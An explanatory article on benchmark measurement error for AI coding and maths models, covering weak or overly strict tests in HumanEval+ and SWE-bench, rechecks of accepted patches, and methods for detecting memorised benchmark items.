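When a grader marks code by running tests, a pass shows only that the code worked on the inputs tested. The `rolls_left` function from the bakery example takes three numbers. If each can be any whole number from 0 to 999, there are a billion possible inputs, and the original test used one. More inputs help only if they reach the mistake. If a program has a bug in a separate branch for orders of more than 100 trays, a thousand tests with smaller orders will miss it. A test can also run the faulty line and still miss the fault. If the function should also record the sale in a file, a test that checks only the returned number cannot catch a mistake in the file.

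Correct programs can also fail. Suppose a new test calls the function with 4 trays of 12 rolls and 60 rolls sold. The reference solution, whose author didn't consider this case, returns −12. Another programmer's version stops with an error message, because a bakery can't sell 60 rolls out of 48. The task description allows both, but the second program fails because the test expects −12.

A test suite thus has two error rates. False acceptance is the share of wrong programs that pass, and false rejection is the share of correct programs that fail. Together they give the score:

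pass rate = correct share × (1 − false rejection) + wrong share × false acceptance.

If a model writes a correct program for 60% of tasks, it will score 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76% on lenient tests that accept all correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. On stricter tests that reject 5% of correct programs and accept 5% of wrong ones, it will score 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%, one point below its true rate. Of the 17 points lost, 14 come from wrong programs that no longer pass and 3 from correct programs that now fail.

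Bad tests can produce the same gap. If the new suite catches no additional wrong programs but rejects 28% of the correct ones, the score is 0.60 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.40, which is again 59%. Because the scores are the same, someone has to look at the rejected programs to tell this suite from the good one.

Lenient tests also make differences between models look smaller. A second model that is right on 70% of tasks scores 82% on the lenient tests, 6 points ahead of the first. On the stricter tests it scores 68%, 9 points ahead, which is close to the true gap of 10.

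### More tests for short functions

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, the 2023 paper on HumanEval's tests, uses a tool called EvalPlus. A language model first writes varied inputs for each task. A program then makes many more by altering these inputs without changing their type, for example by replacing one whole number with another or dropping an item from a list. The reference solution runs on every input, and its output becomes the expected answer. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) describes this as a combination of mutation and differential testing. Differential testing means running two programs on the same input and comparing the results.

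The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original, or 764.1 per task on average. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) reports that the EvalPlus team tested 26 models and found that the added tests lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% and pass@k at higher k by up to 28.9%. Larger drops are expected at higher k because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the original tests. If each wrong program has an independent 10% chance of passing, ten wrong attempts at one task produce at least one false pass 65% of the time.

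Those models are now outdated, and HumanEval+ is nearly saturated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.1% on it with a plain prompt in İşcan's experiments. The method also works best for short functions, because a program can generate hundreds of inputs for them. A SWE-bench task involves a whole software project, where a useful test may need a database or a particular sequence of calls.

### Accepted patches that behave differently

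In SWE-bench, the model usually runs inside an agent, a program that lets it read files and run commands. The agent submits a patch, a set of edits to the project's code. Each task comes with a reference patch, the fix the project's developers adopted. Most recent work uses SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI published in 2024 after hiring 93 developers to filter out tasks with overly specific or unrelated tests.

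Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked the 877 patches by three agents that had passed on this subset. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Wang and colleagues first ran all the developers' test files, except tests of coding style. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, but the existing decoding function no longer worked with the output.

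These failures are hard to dispute, because the tests came from the projects themselves. To look for further mistakes, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

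A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behavior on which the patch and the reference differed.

The original tests failed to catch a wrong patch to SymPy, an algebra library. Users had reported that creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but SymPy then accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. Another case involved a crash when saving figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. When a saved figure was loaded, the agent's version left its drawing surface empty, while the developers' version kept it available.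 This case was left undecided because users had asked only for the crash to be fixed.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and added those that had failed only the developers' own tests. They estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong and that this inflates scores by 6.4 points (6.2 in their abstract). If every patch that behaved differently were wrong, the agents would lose 17.3 points. Most of this range exists because the issues are vague, so better tests alone can't narrow it.

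### SWE-ABS, step by step

A later and larger effort, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and rechecked 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The procedure has two stages, and GPT-5 does the writing in both.

The first stage aims tests at the code that the patch affects:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that cover unusual cases.
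2. It then reviews its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, a draft test required an exact error message. The revised test checks only that the message includes a few key words and the relevant column names.
3. A program traces which lines feed data into the changed lines or depend on them, within the same function or class.
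4. If the tests leave some of these lines unexecuted, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so in the second stage GPT-5 writes up to two altered patches per task that should be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. On a sample of 100, their verdicts on behavior matched human ones 98% of the time. If a wrong patch still passes the strengthened tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a patch that behaves like the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

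In another Astropy task, the issue called for the library to ignore case when reading certain data files, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. The wrong patch recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the original tests because they used only the first two spellings.

The original tests of a Django task had a similar gap. The issue asked for a change in how Django gives a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method stores the password in an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the only password in the original test was "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed. The strengthened suite uses a number as the password, and all 25 fail. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong, and a numeric password could cause the same error in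 a real project. But their summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so a stricter judge might have put these patches in Wang and colleagues' undecided group.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches. In 251 tasks, at least one patch that had passed now failed. The leading agent, TRAE with a ByteDance model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The 30 agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. UTBoost, a 2025 tool that also has a language model write extra tests, affected only 10 tasks when Yu and colleagues applied it to the same patches.

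| Way of rechecking accepted patches | Accepted patches | Share rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Developer tests plus PatchDiff and inspection by hand, extrapolated | 877 | 11.0% | 6.4 points |
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

Most of the average drop in the SWE-ABS result came from GPT-5's first set of tests, not from the two named techniques. The first tests alone produced a drop of 10.34 points. Covering the unexecuted lines raised this to 11.30, and using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 14.56.

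The changes in rank are weaker evidence than the drop itself. The new leader is ahead of TRAE by 16 of the 500 tasks (3.2 points), and TRAE originally led the same agent by 7.

Even a strengthened test suite can accept wrong programs, because a program may be wrong in a way that none of thousands of generated tests checks. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, collected 9,347 wrong programs from programming contests and used them to measure how well language models write tests. Tests from the best combination of model and method caught only about 60% of them. The researchers had removed programs with obvious errors and chosen the rest to fail in different ways, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch.

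### False acceptance depends on the programs too

The worked example used the same false acceptance rate for both models. If that held in practice, lenient tests would help weak models most, because they write the most wrong programs. Yu and colleagues also tested a group of agents restricted to a command line and found the opposite.

The agent using Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. If the strengthened tests are right, it failed 42.0% of the tasks, and the original tests accepted 39% of those failures (16.4 points). The agent using Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model, fell from 8.0% to 5.6%. It failed 94.4% of the tasks, and the original tests accepted only 2.5% of those failures. A strong agent's wrong patches tend to be nearly right, whereas a weak agent often breaks something obvious or never finds the right file, which even a poor test catches.

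The stronger agent lost seven times as many points as the weaker one, but a smaller share of its original score (22% against 30%). A larger gap in points on strengthened tests therefore does not show that a model is worse, and a benchmark's tests may become too lenient for new models even if nobody changes them.

### Hard tasks with weak tests

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have stronger tests. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, in several programming languages, and the best agent had solved 45.89% of it, compared with 78.8% of Verified. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified. In 97 of the 150 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

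The two drops are similar partly because of sampling. The 150 tasks came only from tasks that at least one agent had passed. Stricter tests can't lower an agent's score on a task that no agent has passed, so leaving such tasks out makes the average drop larger than it would be on the full benchmark. The Verified figure covers all 500 tasks.

Yu and colleagues conclude that task difficulty and test strength are "orthogonal", meaning unrelated. Two benchmarks can't establish that there is no relationship at all, but they do show that a wrong solution can easily pass the tests for a hard task, so even a low score on a hard benchmark can be too high. Difficulty depends on the work needed to find and make the right change, while test strength depends on what the developers checked when they wrote tests for a patch they already had.

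### Correct programs that fail

Stricter tests can reject correct fixes. Yu and colleagues checked the strengthened tests of all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests were tied to details of the reference patch, even though GPT-5 had already reviewed them for this fault. One of these tasks came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The reference patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. That limit was not in the issue, and the standard limit of 240 would also have fixed the crash, but a generated test required at most 42.

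The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the main results. If the tasks had kept their original tests, the average drop would have been 11.22 points rather than 14.56, with 1,683 rejected patches rather than 2,184. Even after correction, about a tenth of the tasks produced nearly a quarter of the rejections. Their original tests could have been unusually weak, or the corrections could have been incomplete.

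Yu and colleagues report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. This is the share of tasks with a faulty test, whereas the false rejection rate in the formula is the share of correct programs that fail. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But they were sorting the patches by type of error and had no category for correct ones. A reviewer who sees only the issue and the patch would provide a better check of whether the rejected patches were wrong.

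HumanEval+ has at least one reported fault of this kind. İşcan left out task 32 when testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the task's added test tried to unpack several values from a correct answer that is a single number. The task worked with the grading code used for a smaller model in the same study, so the fault may depend on how a grader runs the test. One bad task in 164 changes a score by 0.6 points, which hardly matters for a weak model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 8 of the other 163 tasks, so this test would have added a ninth failure.

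The developers' original tests reject correct work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details. Other tests cover more than the task asks for. In one SymPy task, they check the fixes for three separate issues, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

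OpenAI started the audit because progress had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best result at the time. The true ceiling may be higher, because a faulty test doesn't always fail every correct patch, or lower, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

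SWE-ABS and this audit found opposite errors in the same 500 tasks, and both can be right. False acceptance of wrong patches raises scores, and false rejection of correct ones lowers them. The errors may partly cancel in the overall score, but the list of solved tasks still includes some that agents failed and omits some that they solved. SWE-ABS can't correct false rejections, because Yu and colleagues rechecked only patches that had passed the original tests. TRAE's 62.2% may therefore underestimate how often its patches were correct.

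### Where the two benchmarks stand

OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing the faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Old scores on both are still useful for rough comparisons. An agent that resolves 60% of Verified is almost certainly better than one that resolves 20%. Differences of a few points near the top are much harder to interpret, since they may depend on which agent happened to make the same choices as the reference patch. Anyone using the result on Pro needs to know which tasks are broken and whether their tests are too strict, which lowers the score, or too lenient, which raises it.

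### The same patches, marked again

A drop from strengthened tests differs from a drop on reworded or renumbered questions because the model doesn't answer again. Yu and colleagues ran more tests on patches that the agents had already submitted, so neither sensitivity to wording nor luck in a second attempt can explain the result. One-sided changes would be evidence of a decline if the model had given new answers, but here they are not, because added tests can only turn passes into fails.

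The same TRAE patches scored 78.8% on the original tests and 62.2% on the stricter ones. To the extent that the new rejections are justified, the original score overstated the agent's reliability.

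## Memorised benchmark items

A model's patch can pass every test, original or added, because the model saw the fix during training. Stricter tests cannot detect this, so researchers who suspect contamination alter the questions, write new ones, or probe what the model remembers.

### What a model can carry over from training

A model that has often seen the rolls item with the answer 18 in training may return 18 without doing any arithmetic. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorisation" only for such near-exact retrieval, which typically works only if the wording has barely changed. A model may also have learnt the method from a worked example (multiply trays by rolls per tray, then subtract the rolls sold) and repeat it with other numbers. Or it may have learnt the benchmark's style without seeing any test question. For example, training on thousands of imitations of GSM8K could lead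 it to favour solutions with a few simple steps and a positive whole number as the answer.

| Change | Stored answer | Stored solution | Familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | still correct if the model recognises the question | still works | still helps |
| New numbers | usually wrong | still works | still helps |
| Method-changing edit | usually wrong | fails | mostly still helps |
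| New question that imitates the benchmark | no use | works only if the method is a common one | still helps |
| New question from another source | no use | works only if the method is a common one | helps little |

Rewording a question stops some models from reciting a memorised answer, but may not stop others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Rewording the questions removed the score gain from these copies, and so did changing only the numbers. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and a larger one may recognise a reworded question. The GSM8K stories rewritten by Singh and colleagues keep the original answers, so a model that recognised the calculation could still recite the result.

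### How much memory adds to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and always gets those right. It solves each of the others with probability a. If the variants are equally hard and memory is no help with them, then

original accuracy = m + (1 − m)a,

variant accuracy = a,

gap = m(1 − a).

Suppose a model has memorised 25% of the original items and can solve 60% of items without memorisation. It scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70% on the originals and 60% on the variants. The gap is only 10 points because the model would have solved 60% of the memorised items anyway.

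For the same reason, a strong model can memorise many benchmark items and show almost no gap. At a = 0.95, memorising a quarter of the items adds 1.25 points, and memorising all of them adds 5. A small gap on a nearly saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the training data was clean. The formula also predicts larger gaps on harder questions, where a is lower.

The share m counts only items that the model has memorised well enough to answer, which may be far fewer than the benchmark items in its training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 53.27% on six benchmarks after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each whole benchmark. It averaged 42.47% after training on 15,000 clean examples instead. In the formula, a gain of 10.8 points from that baseline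 corresponds to m = 19%, even though every benchmark item was in the training data. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average, 61.18%.

Models can also forget benchmark questions they saw in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions early in training and found that later training could erase the benefit, though some of it remained for questions repeated 144 times. *LeakScale* (2026) accordingly treats exposure as an intervention whose effect on the score has to be measured. Finding a test question in the training data shows that the score may be inflated, but not by how much.

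The memorised items may also be easier than the rest. If the model would have solved 90% of them without memory, memorising a quarter of the benchmark adds only 2.5 points. Training on test questions might also make the model better at mathematics in general, in which case part of the gain is real. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) checked this by comparing contaminated and clean models on other benchmarks that test the same skill. Fine-tuning widened the contaminated models' lead on the leaked benchmark but not on the others, so the extra lead did not come from a general improvement.

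Memorisation can raise or lower the variant score, contrary to the assumption that it has no effect. A memorised method still works when the numbers change, which raises the score and hides part of the contamination. A memorised answer can lower the score. Suppose that in the example above the model gives the old, now wrong, answer to half of the variants of memorised items. It then solves only 30% of those variants, so its variant score falls to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 52.5% and the gap grows to 17.5 points. This score underestimates how well the model can answer unfamiliar questions.

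*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence of memorisation. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, subtly changes a condition in well-known elementary problems in Chinese, and leading models of the time lost more than half of their performance on the changed versions. Neither extra instructions nor solved examples fixed this. Some of the loss may not reflect poor reasoning, since a reader who recognises a famous puzzle may reasonably take one odd detail for a typing error.

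### New questions in the style of GSM8K

The best-known use of new questions to test for contamination is now mainly of historical interest. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones with a given number of steps. A second person solved each question without seeing the writer's answer, and the team dropped those on which the two answers differed. They then discarded more questions until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205 of 2,108 questions.

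The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse on the new questions, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral filtered the training data for that model alone, and think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new questions whether or not it has seen the old ones. This fits the formula, in which the gap shrinks to zero as a approaches 1.

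Even the models with large gaps had not simply memorised the benchmark. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k, which puts m, the memorised share of the benchmark, at 12% or somewhat more. This estimate assumes that memorisation caused the whole drop, but Phi-2's gap on GSM-Symbolic came from arithmetic with larger numbers. GSM1k's answers are similar in size to the original benchmark's, which should reduce this problem, but the numbers in intermediate steps are not controlled.

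The obvious objection is that the new questions may be harder. Zhang and colleagues tried several checks:

- They showed people four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k and asked for the odd one out. People found it 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that the new set is no harder, but it measures speed more than accuracy, and with so few people a real difference of half a question could go unnoticed.
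- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which learnt from text older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. Both are so weak at mathematics that a difference could hardly show.

If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, all models with room to fall should have scored lower on it, yet many models at every level of accuracy did about equally well on both sets. A general difference in difficulty also cannot explain why the drop was concentrated in certain model families.

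Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between memorisation and the gap. They computed the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Llemma, a mathematics model, was an exception. It assigned high probability to the questions, and its public training data contained a few of them, but it had hardly any gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was another, with one of the largest gaps but a fairly low log-probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those scores leaked correct lines of reasoning.

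"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" suggests that developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Resemblance in style alone is not a convincing explanation for lower scores on GSM1k. People could barely tell the two sets apart, so training on similar questions should have helped almost as much with GSM1k. To explain the gap, the training data would have to be closer to the actual test questions, such as reworded copies of them.

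### MATH questions turned into programs

Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, reported far larger drops. They rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test questions as short programs that generate new versions solved the same way. One original question is to find the probability that the two Es are not next to each other after shuffling the letters of SIXTEEN. The program generates another word with two neighbouring Es and computes the new answer.

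Srivastava and colleagues ran the programs three times and counted a question as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. By this measure, GPT-4's score fell from 25.98% to 10.82%, a relative drop of 58%. The other models had relative drops of up to 80%. The researchers call this relative drop the "reasoning gap" and describe a gap of 100% as full memorisation.

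That reading is too strong, because the scoring rule produces a gap by itself. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each version with probability 0.6 gets all four right only 13% of the time, a relative drop of 78%. But chance is probably not the main cause here. It would produce a drop of 40% with one new version, 64% with two and 78% with three. The measured drops were already close to their final size with one, so most of the failures must have been consistent.

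Some consistent failures come from harder or faulty questions. One original question has two spinners with single-digit labels and asks for the probability that the product of two spins is an even two-digit number. The published program that generates new versions can produce labels of up to five digits and products of up to ten. It can also give the first spinner several extra labels while the text still says it has four sections. GPT-4 replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious, but it was a sensible reply to questions like these. The prompts also did not ask the models to write out their steps, and large numbers are especially hard to work with otherwise.

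Some errors in the method do not enlarge the gap. GPT-4 solved 541 questions in every version, but 239 of these could not be varied, so their "new versions" repeated the original question. GPT-4 may have memorised any of those 239.

### Finishing a question from its beginning

A completion test avoids most of these problems by checking directly for memorisation. The researcher gives the model only the first part of a benchmark question and lets it continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, and the rest is long enough to be hard to guess, the model has almost certainly seen the text before.

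In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could complete questions from MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, when given only the opening words. One question is how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

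The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to the same truncated MATH-500 questions 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the truncated LiveMathBench questions, which were newer than the Qwen model, Qwen did so only 2% of the time.

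Difficulty can't explain the difference between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, because they are two years of the same American competition and a question's difficulty has little to do with whether a model can reproduce its wording. Age alone doesn't determine this either, since the MinervaMath questions date from 2022 and the model could complete hardly any of them. The length of the missing part also matters. Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions exactly when it was shown the first 80% of each, so a short ending is sometimes easy to guess.

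The test shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised about half of MATH-500. It doesn't show how far the score would fall without memorisation, because the model might have solved many of the same questions anyway. Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen models do well on recent mathematics benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues used the result to explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found that only correct rewards produced steady gains, and they conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than contamination, because the new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, graded by closeness to the correct value.

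### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench

SWE-bench is especially exposed to memorisation because its tasks come from popular public projects, where anyone can read both the bug report and the fix. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the core of a Django fix from a fragment of the bug report, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that another fix changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix and its line numbers from only the task's identification number. The audit does not give the number of tasks each model had memorised.

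Memory can raise a model's score, as it did on a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible. Memory helps most when tests are overly narrow, because an equally skilled programmer who has never seen the fix will fail them.

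Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured recall more systematically. They gave each model a task's identification number and a few facts from the bug report, then revealed more facts round by round. Human experts judged whether the replies contained task details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model showed some sign of remembering more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

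They then disguised the projects with four changes. They reworded the bug report. They consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them. They also reordered the definitions in the relevant files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Each reordered or rewritten project had to pass the tests it had passed before and still contain the bug. The last column of the table gives the share m calculated from the formula, assuming the disguise removed only the effect of memory.

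| Model | Original | Disguised | Gap | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | 25% |

DeepSeek-v4-Flash has the smallest gap but a larger implied m than GPT-5.1, because it can solve more of the tasks without relying on memory. New names caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested with new names alone. Rewording the bug report lowered the score of one of those models by 2 points and did not lower the other two.

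Disguising the code probably removes more than the advantage of having memorised the tasks. Knowing a popular library is a real skill, and someone who has worked with Django for years would also slow down if every familiar name changed. The new names may also be less informative than the old ones. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions on the disguised version, compared with 37 on the original, to arrive at the same patch.

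Chen and colleagues applied the disguise to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini to check whether it makes tasks harder in general. The model solved 17.27% both with and without it. This is a weak control because the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and chance could easily hide the same proportional loss here, which would be four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, since it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and by only 8% on the new tasks. One would expect this difference if the original names had mainly helped in projects the model already knew.

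The strongest models of 2026 can recall whole programs. *E2E-SWE* (2026) gives agents the specification of an existing public project and has them build it. The researchers measured the share of 12-token sequences in each result that also occur in the existing code (a token is a word or symbol). Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed similar overlap, while eight other models never exceeded 50%.

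OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Exposure could still explain part of the rise in scores on the benchmark's public tasks, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI.

### Separating memory from difficulty

Publication dates offer a simple check, because a model can't have memorised a question that appeared after its training ended. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) used training cutoffs to study questions about software projects from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found that some of the models' replies repeated accepted answers almost word for word. Accuracy also fell substantially when models were told to ignore what they already knew, but that instruction rules out ordinary knowledge as well as memorised answers, so the fall doesn't measure memorisation alone.

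Newer questions may also be harder, so a date comparison needs a second model. If a model with similar accuracy and no sign of contamination loses 4 points on the new questions, and the suspect model loses 10, memorisation accounts for roughly 6 of those 10 points. If the comparison model has memorised some items too, this estimate will be too low.

Researchers who control a model's training can split one benchmark into questions the model trains on and questions they hold back. Both groups come from the same source, so publication date can't make one harder. For *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), researchers trained a small model on some questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and compared 200 of these with 200 they had held back. They could not be sure that the starting model had never seen SQuAD, so they claim only to measure the effect of the additional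 exposure.

The most specific check for a finished model combines a completion test with variants. The researcher sorts the original items by whether the model can complete them from memory, then measures the gap between original and variant scores in each group. With a = 0.6, the formula predicts a fall from 100% to 60% on the remembered items and no fall on the rest. If scores fall equally in both groups, the variants are probably harder or the model is sensitive to the changes themselves. Chen and colleagues came close to this design when they ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Its score fell more than any other model's, but they did not run it on the remaining 200 tasks, where a much smaller fall would have suggested memorisation.

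## Variants that are harder than the originals

If a model's score falls as much on variants of questions that weren't in its training data as on variants of questions it memorized, the variants may be harder than the originals, even if nobody intended that. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, as in the renumbered rolls item, and a clause added for variety may require another step. A small edit can also remove a feature, such as a symmetry, that made a short solution possible.

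Filtering can also make a benchmark harder. Singh and colleagues rewrote the stories of GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus questions, using a filter of adjustable strictness to discard variants on which three reference models agree. At the medium setting, most models scored 7% to 19% below their GSM8K level. At the strictest setting, the average loss was about 28%.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Its accuracy on questions with n steps is pⁿ. If p is 97%, the model gets 89% of four-step questions right and 78% of eight-step questions. Its score is about 10 points lower on the longer questions even though it is just as accurate at each step.

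| Reliability per step | Four steps | Eight steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 1.9 points |
| 97% | 88.5% | 78.4% | 10.2 points |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 22.6 points |
| 84% | 49.8% | 24.8% | 25.0 points |
| 70% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 18.2 points |

Under these assumptions, doubling the number of steps lowers a model's score by at most 25 points. The drop is largest for models that solve about half of the shorter questions, so a mid-level model can look more fragile than a weak one.

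Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which makes the drop in score smaller than the formula predicts. The drop can also be larger. Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% on the plain GSM-Symbolic questions and 41.8% on P2, which adds two conditions. If a plain question takes four steps, 79.1% corresponds to 94.3% accuracy per step, and at that rate a question would need about 15 steps to bring the score down to 41.8%. Two extra conditions don't add 11 steps, so either the new steps were much harder for Gemma than the old ones, or it handled the whole question worse when the question was longer.

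### Larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers in GSM-Symbolic close to the originals so that arithmetic would have little effect on scores, although the integers were still somewhat larger. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the numbers larger on purpose. Their tool, GSM-Ranges, takes 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and replaces the numbers at six levels of increasing size. Level 1 keeps the number of digits, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and level 6 uses numbers from one million to ten million. When a question multiplies two numbers, only one of them is made larger. Each question has 50 versions per level.

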